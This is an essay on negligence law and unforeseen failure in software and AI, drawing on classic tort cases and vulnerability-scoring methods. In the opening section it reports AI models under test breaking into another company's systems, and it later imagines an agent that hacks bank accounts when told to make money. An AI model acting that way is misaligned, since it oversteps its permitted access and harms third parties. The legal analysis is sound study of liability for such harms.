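# Negligence and unforeseen failure in computer security, with comparisons from chemical, nuclear and aviation safety

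## The question, and how negligence is judged

Negligence, in law, is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take, where the failure causes harm of a foreseeable kind to someone entitled to that care. In disputes about computers, most of the argument is about whether the harm was foreseeable. Courts ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised a risk of that kind of harm before the event. Companies that make software or AI systems often say after a failure that nobody expected it. If a reasonable person would not have recognised the risk, the victim usually has no claim. Operators of chemical plants, nuclear reactors and airlines have dealt with unforeseen failures for longer, and they work under rules for hazards that nobody has yet identified.

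A developer who says "We did not see this coming" may be offering an excuse or admitting a fault. It seems unfair to blame a careful developer for a danger that nobody could have known about. But finding out what a powerful system might do is part of the job of building it, so a surprised developer may simply not have looked. Both readings circulated in 2026, after AI models under test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that misaligned behaviour (roughly, a model doing what its developers did not want) can lead to "outcomes that developers may not have anticipated". Fortune (2026) reported worry that even sophisticated companies could be "caught off guard". In *The Great Misalignment*, the commentator Gravestein wrote that the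 incident could be seen as gross negligence at OpenAI, or as a sign that coding models are so powerful that the whole industry is struggling to contain them. Gravestein thought both could be true, which seems right, because a model that is hard to contain calls for more care in containing it.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

The person who sues, the plaintiff, normally has to prove four things:

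1. Duty: the defendant owed the plaintiff reasonable care.
2. Breach: the defendant did not take that care.
3. Causation: the lapse brought about the harm.
4. Damage: there was a real loss, such as an injury or a wrecked computer.

Open Casebook's *Negligent Torts* gives the standard of proof as the greater weight of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. The plaintiff has to persuade the court, to that standard, that a reasonable developer would have recognised the risk. A developer who pleads surprise does not have to prove that the failure was unforeseeable.

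Courts differ on how many elements negligence has. UBC Wiki, a Canadian reference site, reports lists of two to five, and some scholars prefer five because "causation" covers two separate questions. The factual question is whether the harm would have happened anyway, and the legal question is whether the harm is closely enough connected with what made the conduct careless. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, gives the classic example of a father who hands his child a loaded gun, which the child drops on somebody's foot. The father was careless, but the claim fails. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might fire it, and an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much.

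A duty of care is seldom hard to establish when software causes physical injury or property damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that under US law a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. English law looks similar. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in 2026 that accidental AI harms outside any contract will often fall under ordinary negligence. According to the law firm Freshfields, the questions are the familiar ones of duty, breach, causation and foreseeability, and the outcomes will depend heavily on the facts.

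A defendant who pleads surprise must therefore usually argue that there was no breach, and the test for breach is objective. The leading case is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English decision about a haystack. Menlove had built it near the edge of his land, and the hay was in such a state that people argued about whether it would catch fire. They warned him repeatedly over five weeks. He had insured his stock, and once answered that "he would chance it". He did cut a sort of chimney through the stack, but this may have made things worse. The hay heated up, caught fire and destroyed two cottages belonging to Vaughan.

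Menlove's lawyer argued that the jury should have considered only whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. If he had, the lawyer said, he should not have to pay for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". Chief Justice Tindal rejected this. He reasoned that individual judgment varies as much as the length of people's feet, so a rule that followed it would be no rule at all. The jury had to compare Menlove with a person of ordinary prudence. A developer's honest surprise is therefore evidence of what that developer believed, but it does not by itself decide whether the developer was negligent, because the court considers what a reasonable developer would have believed.

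Not knowing about a danger does little to help a defendant unless a reasonable person would also have been unaware of it, but knowing about it makes the defendant's position worse. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the makers of a role-playing chatbot over her son's suicide. According to the newsletter fathomai, the court let her negligence claim go forward based on the allegation that the developers knew of the product's inherent risks.

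Sometimes a reasonable person would not have foreseen the accident either. The Court of Exchequer gave the definition of negligence that law students still learn in *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks Co* (1856). The company had installed a fire plug, a kind of early hydrant, which worked well for 25 years. Then, during one of the most severe frosts on record, ice formed around the plug and water escaped from the main into Blyth's house. The jury found for Blyth after the trial judge told them that removing the ice would have prevented the accident, but the appeal judges overturned the verdict. Baron Alderson held that a reasonable man prepares for the temperatures of ordinary years. Baron Bramwell thought it "monstrous" to blame the company for an accident whose cause remained unclear for months.

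Blyth's lawyer had cited the haystack case. Bramwell replied that people had repeatedly warned the man with the haystack (the legal research service Alexi reproduces his reply). Much of the later law on unforeseen harm concerns whether a company is more like that man or the waterworks that Blyth sued.

### Hand's formula, and where it stops working

"Reasonable care" is vague, and the American judge Learned Hand made the best-known attempt to define it precisely in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). The case concerned the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour and moored in New York harbour in January 1944. A tug crew adjusted its lines badly, and it broke adrift with five other barges. It hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it, and it sank. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee,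 who was employed to look after the barge, had left 21 hours earlier without a good excuse.

Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was also at fault. He found no general rule about absent bargees in the earlier cases, and explained why there could not be one. The care an owner owes depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the injury if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who skips a precaution is careless if

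B < P × L

that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its likelihood.

Suppose a software company could have prevented a break-in by spending $20,000 on a review of its code. The chance of the break-in was 1%, and the loss would have been $5 million. Then P × L is 0.01 × $5,000,000 = $50,000. That is more than $20,000, so skipping the review was careless. If the review had cost $60,000, skipping it would not have been careless, even if the break-in happened. According to Perry (2024), the predominant view among courts and scholars is that liability under this formula is meant to encourage efficient conduct, in which people buy the precautions that save more than they cost and no others.

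Modern American law keeps the formula but states it in words. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, lists as factors the burden of precautions, the "foreseeable likelihood" of harm and its "foreseeable severity". Zipursky points out that the word "foreseeable" matters, because courts use the probability as a reasonable person would have judged it before the accident, not the actual probability that someone might work out afterwards.

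If the break-in is of a kind that has never happened, there is no record from which to estimate P. The company should have paid for the review if P was 1%, but was entitled to skip it if P was 0.1%, which makes the expected loss only $5,000. If nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth, the formula gives no answer. A developer who calls a failure unforeseeable may mean that any sensible person would have put P near zero, or that no sensible person could have estimated it at all. The formula supports the developer only in the first case, because a probability that nobody can estimate may not be small.

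When the exact value of P is unknown, a developer only needs to judge whether it is above or below B divided by L, which in the example is $20,000 / $5,000,000, or 0.4%. If the possible loss were $5 billion, the threshold would drop to four in a million, and a fairly vague worry would justify a $20,000 review. Hand himself assigned no numbers to these terms. He noted the short winter days, the wartime traffic and the constant shifting of barges, and held that careless work by others was "not beyond reasonable expectation".

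The other reason is that people can often find out more about P. Under the commentary to the *Restatement*, as Zipursky reports it, reasonable care sometimes includes taking steps to learn how likely an injury is. Investigating is then itself a precaution, with its own burden. This is somewhat circular, because a developer needs at least a rough idea of what a search might find before deciding how much to search. Still, a company that ran no tests would struggle to argue that the probability was unknowable.

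### Four things "surprise" can mean

People who say that a failure came as a surprise may be making any of four claims:

1. This developer did not expect it.
2. No one in the trade expected it.
3. People expected the general kind of harm, but not the route by which it came.
4. No affordable inquiry would have revealed it.

The claim about this developer alone is Menlove's defence, and it fails for the reason Tindal gave.

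A claim about the whole trade is better evidence, because what competent people expected is a fair guide to what a reasonable person would have. It isn't conclusive, since a whole trade can fail to look for a danger. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand cited an 1843 decision against the owners of a schooner that broke loose in a gale with nobody aboard. The owners lost even though leaving vessels empty was the custom in that harbour. But Hand also accepted that custom might settle whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night. Courts therefore give weight to common practice, but how much is hard to predict.

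When people expected a kind of harm but not how it would happen, the outcome of a negligence case depends on how precisely the defendant had to foresee events, which courts have decided case by case. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells an AI model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts. Although neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted this, the researchers think it was at least arguably foreseeable to the developer. They also warn that foreseeability is a "nebulous and pliable concept", and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair. The Hugging Face breach is a real example. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the exact details would have been hard to predict, but that earlier tests had led experts to expect models capable of such an attack.

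Only the claim about affordable inquiry describes an unavoidable surprise, meaning a failure that neither the developer nor a competent peer could have anticipated or guarded against at reasonable cost. This is a demanding standard that even *Blyth* may not meet. Blyth's lawyer told the court that "a scientific man could have foreseen it", the ice was visible in the street, and chipping it off would have cost very little. Bramwell's point about the obscure cause fits an unavoidable surprise well, but Alderson's reasoning better fits a known, low probability.

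Surprises in computer security usually come from vulnerabilities. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, or in its procedures or controls, that someone could exploit or trigger. In practice it is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker did not know about, or had not yet fixed, when an attacker first used it. NIST's *zero day attack* entry uses the phrase "previously unknown", which does not mean unknowable, since the attacker found the flaw. The term leaves open whether the maker could have found it first at a reasonable cost.

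An emergent failure is harmful behaviour that nobody designed and that appears when a system's parts interact or its capabilities grow. Tindal described something close to it in 1837. He imagined a chemist who leaves together ingredients that are harmless separately but liable to ignite when combined, and he thought the chemist would undoubtedly have to pay for a neighbour's burnt property. The comparison is limited because the chemist's ingredients are of a kind known to ignite, whereas a developer may be combining parts that nobody has combined before.

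If a failure really was an unavoidable surprise, a negligence claim fails and the victim bears the loss, as Blyth did when his house flooded. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the UK taskforce expects the same for AI, with developers of general-purpose models not usually liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. Under strict liability, by contrast, a defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developing the most powerful AI systems could conceivably qualify, but note that courts are generally reluctant to extend the list.

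## What has to be foreseen, and by whom

Nobody can foresee an accident in all its detail, so a defendant who describes one precisely enough can nearly always call it unforeseeable. A plaintiff can instead describe it so loosely that anyone would have expected it. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects the same in lawsuits over AI, with injured people describing the risk in general terms and developers emphasizing the particular chain of events.

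If an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, breaks into a hospital's network through a flaw nobody had found before, the developer will say that no one could have predicted an attack through that flaw, and the hospital will say that an agent was always likely to break into something. These statements may both be true, in which case the outcome depends on which one the judge thinks is relevant. English judges dealt with this problem in the 1950s and 1960s, in cases about burning oil, an exploding lamp, a vat of molten cyanide and a hospital anaesthetic.

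### The Wagon Mound

Until 1961 English courts followed a rule that made the question fairly unimportant. It came from the 1921 case *Polemis*, in which dock workers carelessly let a board fall into a ship's hold. The board struck a spark, which lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Nobody could reasonably have anticipated the spark, although a falling board might well have done some damage. The court made the ship's charterers pay for everything because the fire was a direct result of the carelessness.

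The Privy Council, a court in London that heard appeals from Commonwealth countries, abandoned this rule in a case about a ship called the *Wagon Mound*. According to Open Casebook's *Wagon Mound No. 1*, the ship was moored about 600 feet from a ship-repair wharf when its crew carelessly let a large quantity of furnace oil escape into the water. The tide carried the oil to the wharf, and Petersen, in *Overseas Tankship (U.K.) Ltd. v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd*, adds that the men there stopped welding while their supervisor made inquiries. After welding resumed, molten metal fell on cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf and two ships.

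In *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), a wharf's owners sued over a fire fed by furnace oil spilled from a ship. The trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The owners themselves had argued that the spill must have been petrol because it caught fire. In the Privy Council, Viscount Simonds held that a careless defendant is liable only for damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen", so the owners lost. The oil had also congealed on their slipways, but he did not think that this trivial loss could make the defendant liable for a disaster of another kind.

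Simonds supported this by comparing two people who suffer the same unforeseeable damage from one careless act, where one of them also suffers some small foreseeable damage. Under the *Polemis* rule, that person could recover for everything and the other for nothing. Simonds thought no legal system could easily defend that result.

The owners of the damaged ships sued separately, and this time the *Wagon Mound*'s side lost. Their case, *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)*, known as *The Wagon Mound No.2*, reached the Privy Council in 1966 and was reported in 1967. Lord Reid held that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer ought to have known that this kind of oil could catch fire on water, and probably ought to have known that it had happened before. The engineer would also have known that such fires happened only in very exceptional circumstances. But the leak was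 easy to stop, and there was no good reason to let it continue, since discharging oil into the harbour was both an offence and a waste of money.

The courts found the same fire unforeseeable in one case and foreseeable in the other because the evidence differed. The wharf's owners had a reason not to argue that a fire was foreseeable, because their own men had gone on welding near the oil. If the ship's crew should have expected a fire, so should the welders, and in New South Wales at that time a plaintiff's own carelessness defeated the whole claim. The shipowners who sued in the other case could argue that the fire was foreseeable without damaging their own claim. A court's finding that nobody could have foreseen an accident may therefore partly reflect what the parties wanted to prove.

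Reid's reasoning also fits Learned Hand's formula, which requires a precaution that costs nothing even when the probability of harm is small. A reasonable person can ignore a small risk only with some reason for doing so.

### An exploding lamp and a vat of cyanide

After the first *Wagon Mound* decision, judges had to decide what counts as a "kind" of damage. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords considered an accident at an open manhole in an Edinburgh street. Post Office workmen had put a tent over the manhole and lit paraffin lamps around it to warn traffic. One evening in November 1958, they all left for tea. Hughes, who was eight, arrived with his ten-year-old uncle, and they took a lamp into the tent and explored the hole. Hughes then tripped over the lamp and knocked it in. It caused an explosion with flames about 30 feet high, and he fell into the manhole and was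 severely burned.

Experts worked out that paraffin had leaked from the broken lamp, turned to vapour and met the flame. They agreed that nobody would have expected this. The Scottish courts accepted that a child might foreseeably burn himself on a lamp, but dismissed the claim because the explosion was unforeseeable.

All five judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed. Lord Guest reasoned that an explosion is only one way of getting burned, and that burning vapour and burning liquid do not cause different types of accident. Lord Jenkins pointed out that if they did, a boy who tipped the lamp over his clothes could claim damages but a boy whose lamp blew up in his face could not. Lord Reid held that the lamp was "a known source of danger" and that its behaving unpredictably was no defence. It also did not matter that the burns were worse than anyone would have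 expected, because a defendant has to foresee the kind of injury but not its extent.

Nine months later the English Court of Appeal decided a case that looks very similar, *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963, reported in 1964). A factory hardened metal parts by dipping them in a bath of molten sodium cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius. Loose asbestos-cement covers kept the heat in. A workman accidentally knocked a cover into the bath, and it sank. Nobody thought this was dangerous, and two men moved closer to see where it had gone. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned several people, including Doughty, who had come in to deliver a message.

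Imperial Chemical Industries, which used similar covers, ran experiments after the accident. Every time the material got hotter than 500 degrees, it underwent a chemical change that released water, which turned to steam and threw the liquid out. But factories in England and the United States had used such covers for more than 20 years without anyone suspecting this.

The trial judge awarded Doughty £150. He reasoned that everyone knew some substances would explode in such heat, so the factory should have taken every possible precaution against dropping one in. The Court of Appeal overturned the award. Lord Justice Diplock thought the trial judge's rule would amount to strict liability, because it would make the factory liable for any explosion, however carefully it had checked what went into the bath.

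### Whether the two cases fit together

Doughty's lawyer relied on *Hughes*. Everyone knew that an object falling into the bath might splash someone, and that a splash would cause burns. The lawyer argued that the eruption was just a bigger splash, as the explosion in Edinburgh was just an unusual way for a lamp to burn a child. Lord Pearce, who sat in both cases, had called the accident in *Hughes* "but a variant of the foreseeable", but he thought it quite unrealistic to call the eruption a variant of splashing.

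His explanation was that the lamp was a known source of danger and the cover was not. This isn't convincing by itself. The cover may have seemed harmless, but everyone knew that a bath of liquid at 800 degrees was dangerous. Whether the source of danger was "known" again depends on which description we choose, the cover or the bath.

Diplock had a better argument. Doughty's lawyer conceded that the factory would not have been negligent if it had put the cover into the bath on purpose, since nobody had any reason to think this dangerous. Doing the same thing by accident could not be worse. Dropping the cover was careless only because it might cause a splash, and a splash would have travelled about a foot. No splash touched Doughty, so the factory had broken no duty to him. The workmen in Edinburgh, by contrast, had been careless towards Hughes himself. They had left lamps where a child might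 play with them, and would have been at fault even if paraffin could never explode.

This suggests a workable way to reconcile the results. If known dangers already required a precaution to protect the victim, a defendant who skipped it cannot use the surprising way the harm happened as a defence. If the known dangers required no further precaution, an unknown mechanism does not make the defendant negligent. A developer who lets an agent run with internet access when known risks called for isolating it is in much the same position as the Post Office, even if the agent then gets into somebody's network by a method nobody had imagined. A developer who isolated the agent as well as a careful expert would have done is closer to Turner.

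Lord Justice Harman held that the damage in *Doughty* was of an entirely different kind from the damage a splash would have done, although both were burns from the same liquid. On that view, Doughty would have lost even if he had been standing beside the bath when the cover fell, which is hard to reconcile with what Guest wrote about burning vapour and burning liquid. The legal database entry *Doughty v Turner Ltd CA 1964* lists the decision as doubted by the Privy Council in 2004, in a case about a police officer who opened fire in a bar.

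### Whose knowledge counts

Someone could have discovered the reaction in *Doughty* at any time in those 20 years just by putting a piece of the cover into a hot bath. The judges excused the factory because it had bought the covers from a reputable maker, on the recommendation of the firm that made the furnace, and used them as everybody else did. Doughty was not suing the maker of the cover, which might have found it harder to justify never having done this test.

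Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a defendant as knowing because a competent person in the same role would have found it out. This doctrine prevents defendants from benefiting from their own failure to read or test. How much a defendant should have found out depends on its role and on the date.

Both points come up in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), a Court of Appeal case. On 13 October 1947 two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield. Dr Graham, the anaesthetist, gave each a spinal injection of a drug that came in sealed glass ampoules. Both were left paralysed from the waist down.

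The outside of an ampoule could carry germs to the needle, so Graham and a senior colleague at the hospital had started storing the ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant. Graham knew that phenol in a patient's spine would be extremely dangerous, and he checked every ampoule for cracks. He did not know that glass can have cracks too fine to see. Phenol had seeped through such cracks into both ampoules.

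The judges held that the anaesthetist was not negligent, because competent anaesthetists in 1947 did not generally know of this risk. A textbook first drew the British profession's attention to it in 1951. Lord Justice Denning warned against hindsight bias, or looking at "the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". He added that a hospital which kept using the method after the textbook's warning could not complain if a court found it negligent. The whole profession may learn of a danger from an accident that nobody could have foreseen, and hospitals can't then use the same defence for later accidents.

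The men had a good argument. Some hospitals coloured their phenol with a deep dye, which would have shown the leak immediately, and Graham could have arranged this simply by asking a nurse. Lord Justice Somervell replied that Graham had never heard of the practice. American publications had mentioned colouring, but the only British paper found on storing ampoules in this way did not recommend a deep dye. Somervell thought it wrong to call a doctor negligent just because some other hospitals did things differently. The decision seems defensible, though it depends on how widely a provincial anaesthetist in 1947 should have read. If Graham had designed the ampoules and sold them to every hospital in the country, the court would probably have expected more of him.

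American judges expected more of manufacturers in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973). Clarence Borel had installed insulation containing asbestos for 33 years. He developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and then a cancer called mesothelioma, and died before the trial. The manufacturers argued that they could not have foreseen the danger to insulation workers when they sold the products, but a federal appeals court upheld the jury's verdict against them. The court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert on its own product. This meant keeping up with scientific research and testing the product, with more testing where the possible danger was greater. The evidence suggested that none of these companies had ever tested what their products did to insulation workers.

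The verdict rested on strict product liability for failing to warn, so *Borel* isn't purely a negligence case. But a maker only had to warn of dangers it could reasonably have foreseen, which raised the same question about knowledge as a negligence claim would.

English law reached a similar position for chemical suppliers. *Vacwell Engineering Co. Ltd. v. B.D.H. Chemicals Ltd* (Rees, 1970) describes a fatal explosion after a supplier sold a chemical in glass ampoules without warning that it exploded on contact with water. The supplier had consulted several modern reference works, which did not mention the hazard. Older scientific writing did, and the judge held that the supplier was negligent because it lacked an adequate system for searching it.

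Together, these cases show that a court judges a defendant by what a competent person in the same role would have known, and a competent person makes the inquiries the role requires. A competent anaesthetist reads the professional literature, and a competent manufacturer also searches the scientific literature and tests its product. If those inquiries would have revealed the danger, the court treats the defendant as having known about it.

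A company that made no inquiries may still escape liability if inquiries would have found nothing, because its failure to inquire then made no difference. But it will have no test results to show a judge, and the plaintiff may find an expert who says that an ordinary test would have exposed the problem.

AI developers look more like the manufacturers in *Borel* than like Graham. They build the system, choose its tests, and are often the only people who can test it thoroughly before release. A hospital or small business that uses someone else's model is more like Turner. It can reasonably rely on a reputable supplier up to a point, but it still has to read the warnings.

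### Abungu's argument about unpredictable AI

Many scholars doubt that this rule can cope with modern AI. Yavar Bathaee, one of those whom Abungu sets out to answer, asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system will do if its own builders cannot. Taken at face value, this would give developers better legal protection the less they understood their products. Abungu, a legal researcher at Cambridge, thinks it treats unpredictability as a fact of nature, when developers have in fact chosen it. His argument has four steps:

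1. Developers choose how to build their systems. They could use simpler and more transparent methods, such as decision trees or sets of explicit rules, but prefer large neural networks because these perform better.
2. These choices make the systems opaque and unpredictable. Developers who use reinforcement learning, for example, specify a reward and let the model find its own way of earning it, so they give up the ability to say what it will do in every situation.
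3. It would be unfair for developers to escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that they engineered.
4. Courts should therefore relax the foreseeability requirement in favour of injured people wherever it blocks their claims.

He calls the decisions in the first step "abstraction choices". In engineering, abstraction means specifying a component by its inputs and outputs and leaving everything else out. In an example he borrows from Andrew Selbst and colleagues, the designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and does not consider where the beans come from. AI developers have left out why the system does what it does. For the third step he relies partly on American cases in which judges shifted the burden of proof to a defendant whose own conduct had made it hard for the plaintiff to prove anything.

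The proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers under American law, and only when the injury is caused by an agent that works with little or no human oversight. If an agent broke into a computer network, the network's owner could not use the proposal to recover a financial loss.

It also changes only one stage of the lawsuit. American courts may consider foreseeability when they decide whether the defendant owed a duty, whether it breached that duty, and whether the injury is closely enough connected with the carelessness, which is called proximate cause. The stage matters because judges decide whether there was a duty, and can dismiss a case at that point, while juries usually decide the other two questions. Judges disagreed about where foreseeability belongs in the well-known case *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), in which a railway guard caused a passenger's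 package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring a woman some distance away. The majority held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. The dissenting judges thought foreseeability belonged under proximate cause.

States still differ in how they decide whether a duty exists. According to Abungu, courts in Oregon effectively presume one. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska do too, but allow strong policy reasons to defeat it. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case. Abungu would leave Oregon's approach alone and allow policy exceptions only in extraordinary situations, such as a serious threat to national security. In states like New York, he wants judges to accept a broad category of foreseeable harm, namely any personal injury caused by the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the developer's agent.

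He illustrates this with an agent that schedules operations at a hospital and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies as a result. The developer argues that the mistake came from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. Under New York's approach, a judge might accept this and dismiss the case before a jury heard it. Under Abungu's approach, the case would go ahead because the death falls within the broad category. The jury would still have to decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the death was too remote from that carelessness.

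### Objections to the argument

One objection is that opacity is inherent in the method. A network with billions of interacting parameters is hard to interpret whatever its designers intended, and no developer has ever had the choice between an opaque model and an equally good transparent one. Abungu replies that developers could draw the boundaries of their designs differently, and that this could significantly reduce the opacity. He regards not doing so as a choice, especially when developers ignore known risks.

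This reply answers only part of the objection. He concedes that the transparent alternatives would be less accurate or less scalable, and nobody can run a general-purpose agent on a simple decision tree. For many products, the only alternative was not to build them, and building something useful and hard to predict is not necessarily careless. But a weaker version of his argument still holds. A developer who uses a method known to produce unexpected behaviour can foresee that some will occur, even without knowing what it will be. That seems enough to require precautions that work against many kinds of failure, such as limited permissions, monitoring and a way to shut the system down.

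Developers might also point to their spending on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as evidence that they have not neglected the problem. Abungu answers that this work mostly tries to repair a difficulty the developers created, and that they still put performance first. If they reply that the whole industry builds models this way, he notes that many courts have recognised that an industry's custom can fall short of the care required.

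Another worry is that broad categories make almost any harm foreseeable. "Misuse, misalignment or malfunction" covers nearly every way an agent could hurt someone, so the test would rarely exclude a claim. Abungu accepts the breadth and relies on the restriction to personal injury and on the later stages of the case to limit liability. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object more generally to taking foreseeability out of the duty question. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harm will not make anyone more careful, since people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu responds that he is only moving the foreseeability inquiry to a later stage, and that the prospect of liability might still encourage general precautions, including more transparent models.

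His answer on breadth is sound as far as it goes, but it shows that the proposal would do little about surprise. He accepts that a plaintiff can still lose on proximate cause if the harm was of an unforeseeable type or came about through an unexpected chain of events, which is exactly what a surprised developer will plead. He acknowledges that his fairness argument has implications for proximate cause, but he leaves those rules unchanged because he thinks juries already give both sides a fair chance. His reform would mainly send more cases to a jury. That helps an injured person, who may get access to the developer's test records and a settlement offer, but it leaves open how generally the jury should describe the harm.

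Gabriel Weil, who also argues for strict liability in some AI cases, wants judges to take a broad view of foreseeability at the proximate-cause stage. According to Abungu, Weil would hold a developer liable if the general risk was reasonably foreseeable, even if the specific harm was not. The House of Lords took a similar approach in *Hughes*. Weil's proposal would weaken the surprise defence more than Abungu's reform would, because it applies where developers are most likely to use that defence.

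According to Abungu, Maarten Herbosch agrees that a reasonable developer or user need only have foreseen the category of harm. But in *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) sees much less need for change. He thinks scholars exaggerate how different AI is from other products, and that tort law, which includes negligence, has handled similar difficulties before. In medical malpractice cases, for example, courts already deal with uncertainty about whether a treatment affected a patient's recovery. He recommends targeted refinements, mainly for very complex systems and for those that largely benefit people other than the ones who pay for them. Abungu objects that neither scholar fully explains why courts should respond to unpredictability by widening the range of foreseeable harm rather than narrowing it. His answer is that developers chose the unpredictability, and even the weaker version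 of that argument gives judges a reason to prefer the broad description.

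## Which software flaws could have been avoided

Anyone who writes a large program can foresee that it will contain mistakes. In *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cites estimates of 0.5 to 1 defects per thousand lines of code, from sources dating back to 1986. At that rate, a product with a million lines has 500 to 1,000 defects, and some of them will be vulnerabilities. A court needs to know whether reasonable care would have prevented the particular flaw that caused the harm, because if selling software that probably has flaws were enough for negligence, every software company would be negligent. Security engineers have proposed ways of judging this, though the answers are changing as AI makes flaws easier to find.

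### Why careful developers miss flaws

Testing can only sample what a program does. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion. A computer testing a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all, and most programs accept much larger inputs.

Developers partly get around this with fuzzing, which means running a program on millions of random inputs to find ones that crash it. But fuzzing tends to miss flaws that depend on a very unusual input. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe one in FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every major video service relies on. FFmpeg numbers the slices that make up each video frame, and it also used the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". The two uses never clashed in ordinary frames, which have only a handful of slices.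 But in a frame with 65,536 slices, they would clash, and FFmpeg would treat a nonexistent part of the picture as real and write data where it should not. People had fuzzed and reviewed this code for 16 years without noticing the flaw.

Some flaws appear only when several parts of a program interact. The same researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, report a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. Its networking code failed to check one number, an omission that was normally harmless. A second mistake was in a step that ran only if a number was both below one limit and above a higher one. Genuine network traffic could never meet both conditions, but the missing check let an outsider send a number so extreme that the computer's arithmetic went wrong and both conditions came out true, which crashed the machine. A reviewer who looked at either mistake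 by itself could have correctly judged it harmless.

Attackers make this worse because they choose their inputs. No camera would produce a frame with 65,536 slices, but someone who had read FFmpeg's code could make one on purpose. A long record of trouble-free use is therefore weak evidence that an attack is unlikely. The waterworks in *Blyth* could rely on 25 years of ordinary winters because the severity of a frost does not depend on which fire plugs are weak.

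### Unforgivable vulnerabilities

None of this excuses a login page that breaks when someone types a very long name. Christey (2007), in *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities*, proposed a test for flaws of this sort. Steve Christey worked at MITRE, an American organisation that catalogues publicly known vulnerabilities, and had seen more than 25,000 of them go by. His test has five criteria:

1. Precedence: many other developers, including well-known ones, have made the same mistake.
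2. Documentation: plenty of books, articles and papers explain the problem.
3. Obviousness: anyone who thinks about possible attacks will see it immediately.
4. Attack simplicity: the most common form of the attack works.
5. Found in five: someone could find the flaw within five minutes, with limited testing or a quick look at the code.

A vulnerability is unforgivable if it meets the first two criteria and at least two of the others. Christey thought that a flaw meeting all five strongly suggested a lack of security awareness and testing on the developer's part. These failings are close to what a court looks for when assessing constructive knowledge.

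His examples, which he called the "Lucky 13", include passwords written permanently into a program and administrators' pages that anyone can open by typing the address. Another is SQL injection. Many websites build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command, a badly written site passes that command to the database, which runs it. According to the NCSC, most of the 13 still existed in some form in 2025.

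Whether a flaw could have been avoided depends on more than its type. Christey was more willing to forgive a familiar type of flaw if the developer had built an otherwise solid defence and the attacker needed a very elaborate input to get past it. He also noted that products tend to mature in stages. People first find obvious flaws in the most used features, and much later the remaining flaws take an expert a lot of effort to find. In 2007 the leading web servers had reached the late stages, while much internet telephone software was still at the beginning. A plaintiff could use a comparison like this to show what competent developers can achieve, although the telephone software's makers would reply that far more people had examined the web servers.

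### The NCSC's scoring method

Three of Christey's criteria concern how easily someone could have found or exploited the flaw. In 2025 the NCSC took up his term but asked how easily the developer could have prevented it. The method works as follows:

1. Start from MITRE's 2023 list of the 25 most dangerous types of software weakness, which draws on 43,996 vulnerability records from 2021 and 2022.
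2. List the general measures that prevent these weaknesses. The NCSC calls them top-level mitigations and found 11.
3. Score each mitigation from 1 to 3 for cost, for knowledge (how widely people understand it) and for technical feasibility. A score of 1 is the most favourable.
4. Add the three scores. A total of 3 or 4 makes the mitigation easy, 5 or 6 medium, and 7 to 9 hard.
5. Take an individual vulnerability and work out which mitigations would have dealt with it. If any of them is easy, the vulnerability is unforgivable.

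| Mitigation | What it involves | Cost | Knowledge | Feasibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Checking that input has the expected form | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 (easy) |
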